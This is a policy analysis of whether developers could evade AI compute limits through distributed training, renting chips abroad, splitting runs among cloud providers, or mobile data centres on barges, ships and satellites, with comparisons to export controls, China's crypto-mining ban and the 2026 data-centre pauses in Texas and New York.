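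The step from the second measure to the third has to do with memory. For any number of operations there is a best balance between the size of the model and the amount of text, commonly put at about 20 tokens per parameter. This is known as the Chinchilla rule, after a DeepMind model of 2022. A small site can't hold a large model, so the developer uses up the extra operations by giving a small model far more text than the rule recommends. The model keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Rahman expresses the loss as a second factor, χ. For the largest run, which has 51 times the recommended amount of text, the calculation is:

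2.54 × 10^26 operations × 0.39 ≈ 10^26 centralised equivalent

10^26 × 0.21 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 quality-adjusted

The table gives the totals for five runs. Dividing Rahman's centralised equivalents by η gives the operations performed.

| Target (centralised equivalent, FLOP) | Operations performed | Quality-adjusted | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
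| 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (as Llama 3.1-405B) | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (as GPT-5) | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

(The smallest network overshoots its target slightly.) The costs cover chips, servers and networking equipment, but not electricity, premises or staff.

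A developer could cheaply break the draft treaty's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP by splitting a run across sites. A split run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much as the same run at one site, which a determined developer could also afford. But the cost depends heavily on connection speed. The same split run would cost $13 million with links of 1 gigabit per second and $2.8 billion with links of 10 megabits per second.

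Beyond that point, extra spending brings little improvement, with an increase from $2.3 billion to $3.8 billion raising the quality-adjusted total by only about 11%. For these two runs, Rahman divides each copy of the model between sites, which keeps down the number of copies but forces the sites to communicate at every step. The $3.8 billion network performs no more operations than the $441 million one, so its chips must spend most of the two years waiting. At the rates implied by the 10^25 run, a single site could perform 2.1 × 10^25 operations over the same period with about $24 million of hardware. Rahman's simulator looked for the cheapest way to reach 10^26, not for the best model, so a developer who cared only about quality might find a better arrangement, but the premium would have to fall a very long way to make it attractive.

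Rahman also matches the last row to California's SB 53 and says that a developer could evade it with $3.8 billion of hardware. However, laws of this kind count all operations, including wasted ones, so even the $441 million run is well over the threshold. Spending either sum to avoid safety disclosures would be absurd, and would make sense only for a developer who faced a ban.

### Would the result be a frontier model?

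Rahman's figures don't support his conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models" from sites below every proposed monitoring threshold. The best run in the table is equivalent to about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of well-planned centralised training, which is the estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023. The estimate for GPT-5 is three times as high. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest run for which it has an estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 24 times as high. That estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI relied largely on vague public statements by xAI. Newer models may well have used more, since frontier training compute has grown about fivefold each year.

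The largest data centres have far more capacity than the hidden network. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site at the time could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or one every day and a half, while the hidden network would need two years for one. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to have more than twice that capacity by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now lists it as the largest known AI data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

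This comparison is somewhat unfair to the hidden run because the totals for GPT-5 and Grok 4 include no deduction for too much text, although their developers may also have exceeded the Chinchilla rule. Rahman points out that companies often do so on purpose, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained. Epoch AI found recent open models with up to 480 tokens per parameter, 24 times the usual figure. The real gap is therefore probably smaller than 24-fold but unlikely to disappear.

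Better methods could also make up for some missing computing. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a rate Rahman takes from Ho and colleagues (2024), then after three years a run with GPT-4's computing budget could achieve what once took 27 times as much. A hidden run with up-to-date methods could easily outperform GPT-4. But frontier companies use the same methods, and often better ones that they keep secret. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite more initial training, and that some observers blame weaker algorithms. A secret project that couldn't hire the best researchers might have the same problem.

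A hidden run that used 20 times the computing allowed by the draft treaty would still be a serious breach. But the treaty would leave existing models in use, and several of them were trained with even more computing. The developer would have spent billions on a model that was probably worse than ones already available.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters. The simulator extrapolates these results to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times more copies. The extrapolation matters little for the cheapest run, which needs few enough copies to stay within the tested range. The 10^25 run goes somewhat beyond that range, and the largest runs go far beyond it.

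Rahman says his extrapolations are mostly pessimistic, and a comparison with Epoch AI's estimate suggests he is right about the number of copies. Both estimates start from experiments by Charles and colleagues. Epoch AI's simple calculation gives a sixfold loss at 10,000 nodes, while Rahman's $441 million run loses slightly more than that with several hundred. Nobody has trained a model on this scale, so we can't yet tell which estimate is more accurate.

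Covenant-72B is the best check so far on Rahman's simulator. It matched the quality of Meta's Llama-2-70B with substantially less text, which Rahman takes as support for the simulator. The result shows that distributed training can produce a good 72-billion-parameter model. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better data or training methods since then might have hidden a loss of quality from distribution. The effect of dividing the model between sites is even less certain. With eight divisions and cautious assumptions about compressed activations, Rahman's quality-adjusted total for a network of 2,000 nodes falls by 49%. The Chinchilla rule adds an error that could make the estimate too high or too low, because the rule was fitted to runs of no more than 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

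The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth attempting. If chips, algorithms and budgets are all improving, a developer who starts later can overtake one who has been training for years. The limit is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware, software and investment, expressed as natural logarithms. At the current rates of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 times a year, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would cut the rates to 6%, 50% and 3%, which gives 740 days.

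Those slower rates may be reasonable for the draft treaty, but not for a world governed only by the EU AI Act and SB 53. There, a developer with four and a half months would need more than five times as much hardware to perform the same operations, so the $31 million run would cost over $160 million. Even under a treaty, two years is a long time to keep so many sites secret. Rahman says the networks would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins in six months. That can't be true of each network and its own target, because the simulator chose the cheapest network that would reach the target in two years, and that network would do only about a quarter of the work in six months.

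Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good text and never has to repeat any. He says that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens, but his figures imply many more. A model's training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the model in the 10^26 run has 180 billion parameters:

2.54 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.8 × 10^11) ≈ 2.35 × 10^14 tokens

That is 235 trillion tokens, nearly eight times the roughly 30 trillion that Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth. The developer would have to repeat text, which teaches the model less each time, or generate it with other models. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run would need even more, 2,000 trillion tokens, but the institute presents it as a stress test and expects much of the computing to go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data instead. The 10^25 run needs only about 28 trillion tokens, so a shortage of text would hardly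 affect it.

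## Have limits on computing already moved it elsewhere?

A hidden network of small sites is expensive, so a developer would first look for a cheaper way round a limit. Two earlier restrictions on computing moved some of it abroad. Since 2022, the United States has kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, and some of these companies have rented the same chips in other countries. In 2021, China banned cryptocurrency mining, and miners moved their machines abroad or carried on in secret. In the summer of 2026, New York and Texas paused new data centres. These pauses are the closest of the three restrictions to a limit on fixed sites, but it is too early to see their effect.

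### Why Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't buy

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has widened the controls several times since. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the controls are meant to limit the computing that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models. But they restricted who could receive a chip and did not limit the size of a data centre or the amount of training done there.

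A company can train a model on chips it never receives by renting servers in another country, sending its code and data over the internet, and downloading the finished model. Export law deals with the movement of goods, software and technology, and here the chip doesn't move. BIS used to accept this reasoning. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its earlier guidance that a provider of computing "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that cloud companies had relied on that understanding for nearly twenty years.

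In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that the rule didn't expressly cover a chip that stayed in Malaysia, for example, while a Chinese company rented it. Judging by how BIS enforced the law, renting seemed to be allowed.

The most detailed account of such a deal comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly gained access to about 2,300 banned Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal covered 32 of Nvidia's GB200 systems and was worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it found the Chinese customer, so the export controls appear to have led directly to a new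 cluster abroad. The cluster is equivalent to about 5,200 H100s by BIS's measure of chip performance.

Larger companies have reportedly done the same. The Polish article also mentions allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in rented South-East Asian data centres. The US government has made a similar allegation against the start-up Moonshot AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. ServerNews' *Безоблачно*, a Russian summary of the trade press, reports that ByteDance rented advanced Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle, and that Chinese customers were using restricted chips through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services by 2023. Some customers were therefore renting restricted chips within about a year of the first controls.

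These are press reports and accusations, but Chinese executives have since confirmed the general practice. When the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone would have less advanced computing "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China" (CNA, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

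It is harder to say how much computing moved. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of American AI chips. JPMorgan found that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to addresses in Singapore rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls took effect. But chips billed to Singapore may be used elsewhere, and smugglers probably took some of the four countries' imports on to China. Chinese companies also have ordinary reasons to use data centres abroad, such as serving foreign customers from nearby. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. This is a forecast from before the rules changed, but it suggests that renting had become a substantial source of computing for China.

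Training on the rented chips in Indonesia still happens at a fixed site, so it is no more dispersed than it would have been in Shanghai, but a different government has authority over it. A country that limited only its own data centres could expect some developers to rent large ones elsewhere. To stop them, it would need either help from foreign governments or control over the supply of chips. The United States has that control over chip supply, and it tried to use it in November 2026.

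### The American rule on remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to a chip as well as its export. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach a different bill, the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence package. That bill also contains provisions against Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

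The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went ahead without either bill. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027.

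An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a certain amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS sets the amount at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a score of 15,832, so the threshold is:

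12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Running at half their theoretical speed, 758 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, roughly as much as DeepSeek-V3's training run. The rule therefore allows enough computing to train useful models, though not the largest ones. INF Tech's Indonesian cluster would be almost seven times the threshold.

Chips that are already abroad can also need a licence. If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to companies from the listed countries, BIS treats this change as a transfer of the hardware. Data centres that were already doing this must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already applied where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing.

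Some of this might not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past arrangements contestable. If a court agreed with the critics, Chinese companies could return to renting abroad unless Congress had acted by then.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exemption. BIS is evidently worried that customers will move to the next country, and the worldwide threshold addresses the same problem more generally.

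The rule still has one large gap. According to the National Law Review, it doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because the chips inside them were never exported. A Chinese company that lost its servers in Malaysia could therefore rent equivalent ones in Texas without breaking this rule. That would at least bring the company within reach of American investigators.

Soon after the rule, the start-up Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reported that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia hardware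 and rentals. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and the companies were still waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

Lenders became cautious too. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans totalling $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though the report mentioned no cancellations.

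A move to domestic chips would take Chinese training back to large data centres in China, where the United States has the least influence. It would probably also slow the companies down, because Chinese chips are less advanced and their makers can't keep up with demand. But for a company with billions to spend and government support, weaker chips in one large data centre are still more practical than thousands of secret nodes.

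### Dividing a run among cloud providers

A threshold of 758 H100s would be easy to avoid if it applied to each building separately. A Chinese company could rent 750 from each of ten data centres and have 7,500. BIS therefore counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. That definition suits an operator with several buildings, but it is less clear that it would cover ten unrelated operators whose customer links their machines using low-communication methods, especially as the operators might not know about each other.

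This would be compute structuring, which could also hide a run from a training threshold. If a law applied to runs above 10^25 FLOP, a developer could split a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP equally among four cloud providers, and each would see only 7.5 × 10^24.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes adapting rules from banking. Banks must verify their customers' identities and find out who ultimately owns a company before opening an account for it. Egan and Heim would have the US government impose similar duties on companies that rent out computing, but only for customers who want enough of it to develop a frontier model. The provider would check the customer's identity, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Egan and Heim argue that this would allow finer control than restricting chip sales, because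 a provider can limit how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while a seller can't easily take back a chip.

Identity checks alone do not prevent structuring. Each of four providers could correctly identify the same customer and still not know that it had accounts with the other three. Somebody has to add up the usage, so the providers must either report it to one authority or share it among themselves. If the developer rents through four shell companies, the checks also have to identify the person or company that owns them all.

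Providers might also notice structuring from the traffic. Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which addresses, but they think this would be hard unless providers share information. A developer could also disguise the traffic by delaying some exchanges by several training steps, which would make their timing irregular. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was too slow to deal with the risk, although they were unsure how likely anyone was to try structuring. No developer appears to have been caught dividing a large run this way, but if structuring works, few cases would become known.

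The November rule partly matches the scheme Egan and Heim proposed. A chip seller must now obtain evidence of the data centre's own customer checks, including checks on ownership. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt. But these duties concern customers with ties to embargoed countries, so they wouldn't reveal an American or European developer avoiding a training threshold. The seller also looks at only one data centre's customers at a time.

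Nvidia now applies a cruder test of its own and will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese customers. A provider with 100,000 H100s could meet that condition while renting 50,000 to Chinese companies, 66 times the amount in BIS's rule. Thresholds are already affecting how operators organise their business. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping computing for customers from the listed countries separate.

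### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

The mining ban moved machines as well as customers. Bitcoin miners earn coins by making enormous numbers of guesses. For each guess, a mining machine puts an 80-byte block header through a fixed formula. The header includes a summary of recent transactions and a number the machine can change. If the result is below a target, the miner wins the reward. Only about one guess worldwide wins every ten minutes, so most miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and share the winnings.

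The Chinese government announced a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining in May 2021. Several provinces closed their mines in June, and national agencies declared all such mining illegal in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, estimates each country's share of Bitcoin mining from the internet addresses through which machines connect to some of the large mining pools.

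| Date | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% | 4% | 1% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 17% | 8% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35% | 18% |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% | 13% |

The Cambridge researchers found that the world's total mining capacity fell by 38% in June 2021. That drop was close to China's share before the crackdown, which suggests that most Chinese miners switched off at about the same time. By January 2022, the total was back above its earlier level.

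China's share probably never fell to zero. The estimate was still zero in August but 22% in September, and the researchers doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. They thought it more likely that some miners had kept running all summer and used foreign proxy services to hide their location. If so, the August figures for other countries are too high, because they include machines that were in China. The method can also err in the other direction, since it covers only some pools and can't locate a miner who always uses a proxy.

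The ban doesn't explain all of the growth abroad. China's share had already dropped by 30 percentage points between September 2019 and April 2021, while American companies were building large mines. The price of Bitcoin reached a record in November 2021, which would have attracted investment anyway. Neither trend can account for a 38% fall in the world's capacity in one month, so the ban clearly caused the sudden closures, and it very likely sped up the move to the United States and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan's share later fell when the country ran short of electricity and rationed the miners' supply, so some miners faced a second restriction within months of leaving China.

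Mining is much easier to scatter than training because mining machines hardly need to communicate. A pool sends each machine a short description of the next block, and the machine sends back only its best guesses, without needing to know what the others are doing. Dividing 1,000 machines among 100 barns makes them harder to look after, but they make just as many guesses. By contrast, nodes training a 10-billion-parameter model have to exchange about 10 gigabytes at a time, over 100 million times the size of a block header. Low-communication methods make these exchanges less frequent, but the exchanges are still far larger than those in mining, and adding nodes still carries a penalty.

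Mining is also simpler than AI training in other ways. A mining machine draws about 3 kilowatts, holds no large model in memory and can stop at any moment without spoiling the others' work. It earns its owner money as soon as it is running, whereas a training run may produce nothing of value for months. The miners also already owned their machines, and could sell them, ship them (some were already in containers) or plug them in somewhere less conspicuous.

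Even so, the covert return is a warning for any rule that depends on finding small sites. The Chinese state is unusually powerful and closely controls its electricity companies, yet miners in China still had about a fifth of the world's capacity several months after the ban. Perhaps some local officials tolerated them, and the government may not have searched as hard as states would under a treaty to prevent superintelligence. But the ban did reduce mining in China considerably. The country's share in January 2022 was less than half its April 2021 level, even though hiding cost a miner far less than it would cost an AI developer.

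### The data-centre pauses of 2026

Several American governments have begun to restrict data centres themselves, which neither chip controls nor the mining ban did. New York introduced a year-long halt on new data centres in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's regulators to stop connecting data centres to the main grid until they had audited the projects. ERCOT, which operates that grid, had received requests for 474 gigawatts from large customers, about 90% of it for data centres. The total is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026).

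The audit covers each project's finances, owners, water use, power supply and effects on its neighbours, but not AI safety. The pause applies to data centres of every size and purpose, including cryptocurrency mines, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a large project into smaller ones. ERCOT also postponed a study that would have allocated grid capacity to the first group of large projects.

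According to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), the order may not apply to projects in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or to those that generate all their own power and don't connect to the grid. Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, describes self-powered projects as exempt, without qualification. A developer could avoid the order by installing gas turbines, building outside ERCOT's region (near El Paso, for example) or choosing another state.

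There is no evidence yet that any developer has moved computing elsewhere because of the pause. The reports from August describe the exemptions and mention on-site gas generators as a possible workaround, but they name no project that left the grid queue because of the pause and give no figures for projects moving out of Texas. There is no such evidence for New York either. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reported that policy watchers questioned how much the Texas audits would curb growth, since the state had published few details.

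Developers had some reason to wait. Under draft rules, a project of 75 megawatts or more that left the process would get back only a fifth of its remaining deposit, although regulators were under pressure to return more. A shortage of gas turbines also delays on-site power. A developer who expected a short audit might well have stayed in the queue.

If self-powered sites become more common, it will be hard to say how much the pauses contributed. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), published on the day of Abbott's order, notes that American developers were already installing on-site power faster than those in most other large economies, to avoid long waits for a grid connection. Withdrawals from the Texas queue wouldn't be conclusive evidence either. Requests totaled 474 gigawatts, so many of the projects were probably speculative,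 and some would have been withdrawn without any audit.

Developers could also move training abroad, though Brookings treats whether they will as an open question. Training can take place far from a model's users, so developers have more freedom over where to build. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia offer cheap energy and investment. But foreign sites have their own risks. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East.

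None of these moves would make training mobile or break it into small pieces. A self-powered data centre in Texas is still a fixed site, and its private power station makes it even harder to relocate.

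## Could the computers themselves be mobile?

Companies already build data centres in shipping containers and on barges, and a few have put AI chips into orbit. Nearly all the containers and barges stay in one place while they work, drawing power from a grid or a generator, but their owners can relocate them between jobs. That might let the owners avoid a building permit or move the computers before an inspector arrives. Training on the move is much harder, because the power supply and cooling have to move too. So far only satellites have done it, with very small models.

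### How much power a mobile run would need

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s. Nvidia rates a server with eight of these chips at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and electrical losses come on top. Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure*, a web page by a start-up that designs floating data centres, gives a modelled overhead of about 10% with seawater cooling. That brings the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip:

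16,384 chips × 1.4 kW ≈ 23 MW

At 40% of their theoretical speed, the chips would need 68 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the model. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a run powered by diesel alone would use about 138,000 litres a day, or about four road tankers' worth. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which the cooling system has to remove throughout the run.

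### Containers on land

Armada, which makes containerised data centres, describes a "megawatt-scale" one called Leviathan in its white paper *U.S. AI Dominance* (2025). One megawatt can power about 710 H100s, so the example would need about two dozen containers. Off the grid, each would need a generator that fills roughly another container, and would give off as much heat as 500 two-kilowatt electric heaters. Armada suggests burning waste gas at oil wells for power. This would reduce fuel deliveries, but the container would have to stay at the well, where fast fibre is often unavailable.

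Armada claims that customers can have its containers running within weeks or months, at a small fraction of the upfront cost of a traditional data centre. But a container is also a small fraction of the size of a traditional data centre, so the claim doesn't show whether containers cost less per megawatt.

The largest known fleet of modular data centres mined Bitcoin. According to Sacra's *Crusoe pivots to AI infrastructure*, Crusoe sold more than 425 of these data centres with a total capacity of over 250 megawatts, an average of about 0.6 megawatts each. Miners can scatter such containers among oil wells, but an AI developer would have to either park them side by side and join them with fibre, or use low-communication training and accept its penalties.

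Even one container could matter under a strict rule such as the draft treaty's. A container with 710 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's limit, in about six weeks. It would hold 44 times as many chips as the treaty allows outside declared facilities.

### What moving would hide

A container of AI chips on a lorry looks like ordinary freight, and moving it makes an inspector's list of addresses out of date. But it has to stop somewhere to train, and then it draws as much power and gives off as much heat as the same chips in a building. Unlike a mobile missile, which can stay switched off until someone needs it, a training cluster is useful only while it runs. Moving a chip also doesn't hide its purchase or remove it from a chip registry.

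A developer could keep a training run going while some of its containers were being moved, because low-communication methods tolerate missing nodes. If each container spent two days out of every 14 travelling, the run would lose a seventh of its computing, plus any hardware damaged by vibration. The draft treaty would forbid rotating containers in this way.

Moving a training run is also easier than moving the machines. The full saved state of a 405-billion-parameter model, at 12 bytes per parameter, is about 4.9 terabytes. That fits on a few disks, and a 10-gigabit link could send it in just over an hour. A developer with two clusters could therefore stop training at one site and resume at the other without moving any hardware.

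### Barges and ships

The largest floating data centre in operation appears to be a converted barge in the port of Stockton, California, which Nautilus Data Technologies commissioned in 2021. The trade publication DCD puts its computing load at about 6.5 megawatts. MarineLink's *Floating Data Centers*, an interview with one of the barge's designers, gives 10–12 megawatts, which may include cooling and spare capacity. The barge gets its electricity from the shore (Maritime Professional, *Inside the Data Barge*), connects to an 18-mile fibre ring (Persall, 2021, *Nautilus commissions water-cooled data center at Port of Stockton*) and uses river water for cooling.

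According to DCD, an AI company contracted for 2.5 megawatts on the barge, enough for nearly 2,000 H100s, though the contract doesn't show whether the company trained models there. Nautilus later offered the whole complex for sale at $45 million, or about $7 million per megawatt. That is less than the roughly $9 million per megawatt that Epoch AI's figures imply for new data centres on land, but it is an asking price for a used facility. Enough H100s to fill the barge would have cost about $160 million at 2025 prices, so housing them on a barge instead of on land makes a fairly small difference to the cost of training.

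Larger barges exist only as plans. Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, has nearly finished the basic design of a floating data centre for a Texas river, with two 50-megawatt units that would connect to the local grid. Mediasat's *Samsung aims to build the world’s first large floating data center* (2026) reports that the order depends on a tenant, who hasn't yet signed. Samsung Heavy says it could deliver in 12 months, about a year faster than a builder on land. It admits that floating data centres usually cost more, but claims that Korean labour and a shorter schedule would make up the difference. Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked either claim.

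Japanese companies have a similar idea for old ships. Maruccia's *Hitachi and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers* describes converted vessels that would compute only in port, using land connections, though their owners could move them as demand shifted. The first is due in 2027 at the earliest.

A few start-ups want to compute far from shore. Panthalassa, in Oregon, has raised $140 million to build 278-foot steel structures that would drift in the Pacific and run AI chips on wave power. It aims to begin commercial deployment in 2027, according to TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026). The Scottish company Mocean Energy plans platforms that would each supply 500 kilowatts, but its trial unit produced about 10 kilowatts, enough for seven or eight H100s. The industry magazine *Offshore* reports that Mocean's platforms would use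 satellite links and mainly run finished models rather than train new ones.

A ship with its own engines is a more plausible place to train on the move. The largest cruise ships have generators of more than 90 megawatts, about four times the power needed in the example. Marine engines would burn about 110 tonnes of fuel a day to power the example run, or 7,500 tonnes in total, which the largest container ships can carry. If all the chips were on board, the ship would hardly need a data link, because the crew could load the training text on disks in port. For a model like Llama 3.1-405B, that text is about 60 terabytes.

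Nobody appears to have announced such a ship, and there are good reasons not to build one. Mike Complita, whose firm helped design the Stockton barge, told MarineLink that without shore power, the generators, fuel and backup systems can take up more room than the data centre. Waves can also disturb the servers and the cooling. The owner would be putting more than $500 million of chips on a vessel that is far from spare parts and that a navy could board.

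### Whose law applies at sea

A barge in a river or port is in the territory of the state around it. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a coastal state has sovereignty up to 12 nautical miles from shore and can regulate installations used for economic purposes out to 200. Beyond that, normally only the state whose flag a ship flies has jurisdiction over it. A developer could therefore register a ship in a country with no AI rules and train on the high seas. Lawyers might disagree about whether a drifting platform is a ship or an installation, so jurisdiction over it is less clear.

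Making the computers mobile would defeat a rule about domestic buildings, but not every rule on AI. A government could still regulate its own companies, and the United States could refuse to license exports of the chips. The EU AI Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU, wherever they were trained.

According to MarineLink, the US Coast Guard doesn't inspect floating data centres that are tethered to the shore and carry no passengers. A regulator of data centres could still send inspectors aboard.

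### Computers in orbit

Of the three forms, only satellites always compute while moving. The start-up Starcloud launched a single H100 in November 2025 and trained a small model on it. In October 2026, Google launched a test satellite for Project Suncatcher, its research programme on computing in orbit. The satellite carries four of Google's own AI chips, which together have about the power of one ordinary server. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports that the chips can run for about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool.

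SpaceX has much larger plans. In November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed it to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, under the name Starmind. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* puts each satellite's average computing load at 175 kilowatts and its peak at 250. A week after the licence was granted, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of its newest computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). Elon Musk has said that the first such system will launch in late 2027, but the licence gives SpaceX until November 2033 to put one satellite into service.

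Heat is the basic difficulty. Space is cold, but it has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it from panels. GAO's *Data Centers in Space* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, calls this a potentially major engineering challenge. The heat that a surface gives off depends on its temperature:

heat = ε × σ × area × T⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10^−8), and ε measures how well the surface radiates, about 0.9 for a good panel. At 45°C, each square metre of panel radiates roughly one kilowatt from its two faces combined. The 23-megawatt run would need about 22,000 square metres of panel, or about three football pitches. Heat absorbed from the Sun and the Earth would increase that area.

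A radiator can be smaller if it runs hotter. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* puts the radiator on each Starmind satellite at 110 square metres. If that is the area of one face and both faces radiate, the radiator would need to run at about 80°C under the average load and 113°C at the peak. SpaceX would then need either chips that tolerate hot coolant or heat pumps, which add weight and use power.

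Launch capacity is a more immediate limit. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) notes that SpaceX's goal requires thousands of launches a year, while regulators have approved or cleared about 145 a year for Starship, the rocket it depends on. Starship had reached orbit twice when he wrote the paper. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to reject the plan, but the launch figures don't depend on his opinion.

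No operator has shown that computing in orbit is cheaper than on the ground. Musk has predicted that it will be the cheapest way to train AI within two or three years, according to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*. But in its filing for investors, SpaceX called the technology unproven and warned that its orbital projects "may not achieve commercial viability", as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

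The links between satellites may be less of an obstacle. SpaceX says the lasers on its existing Starlink satellites carry up to 200 gigabits per second, which is slow for chips that share every step of a calculation. But in simulations by Charles and colleagues, low-communication training of a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B needed a hundredth of that speed. Nobody has yet tried to train a large model across several satellites.

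### Whether a satellite escapes a rule on sites

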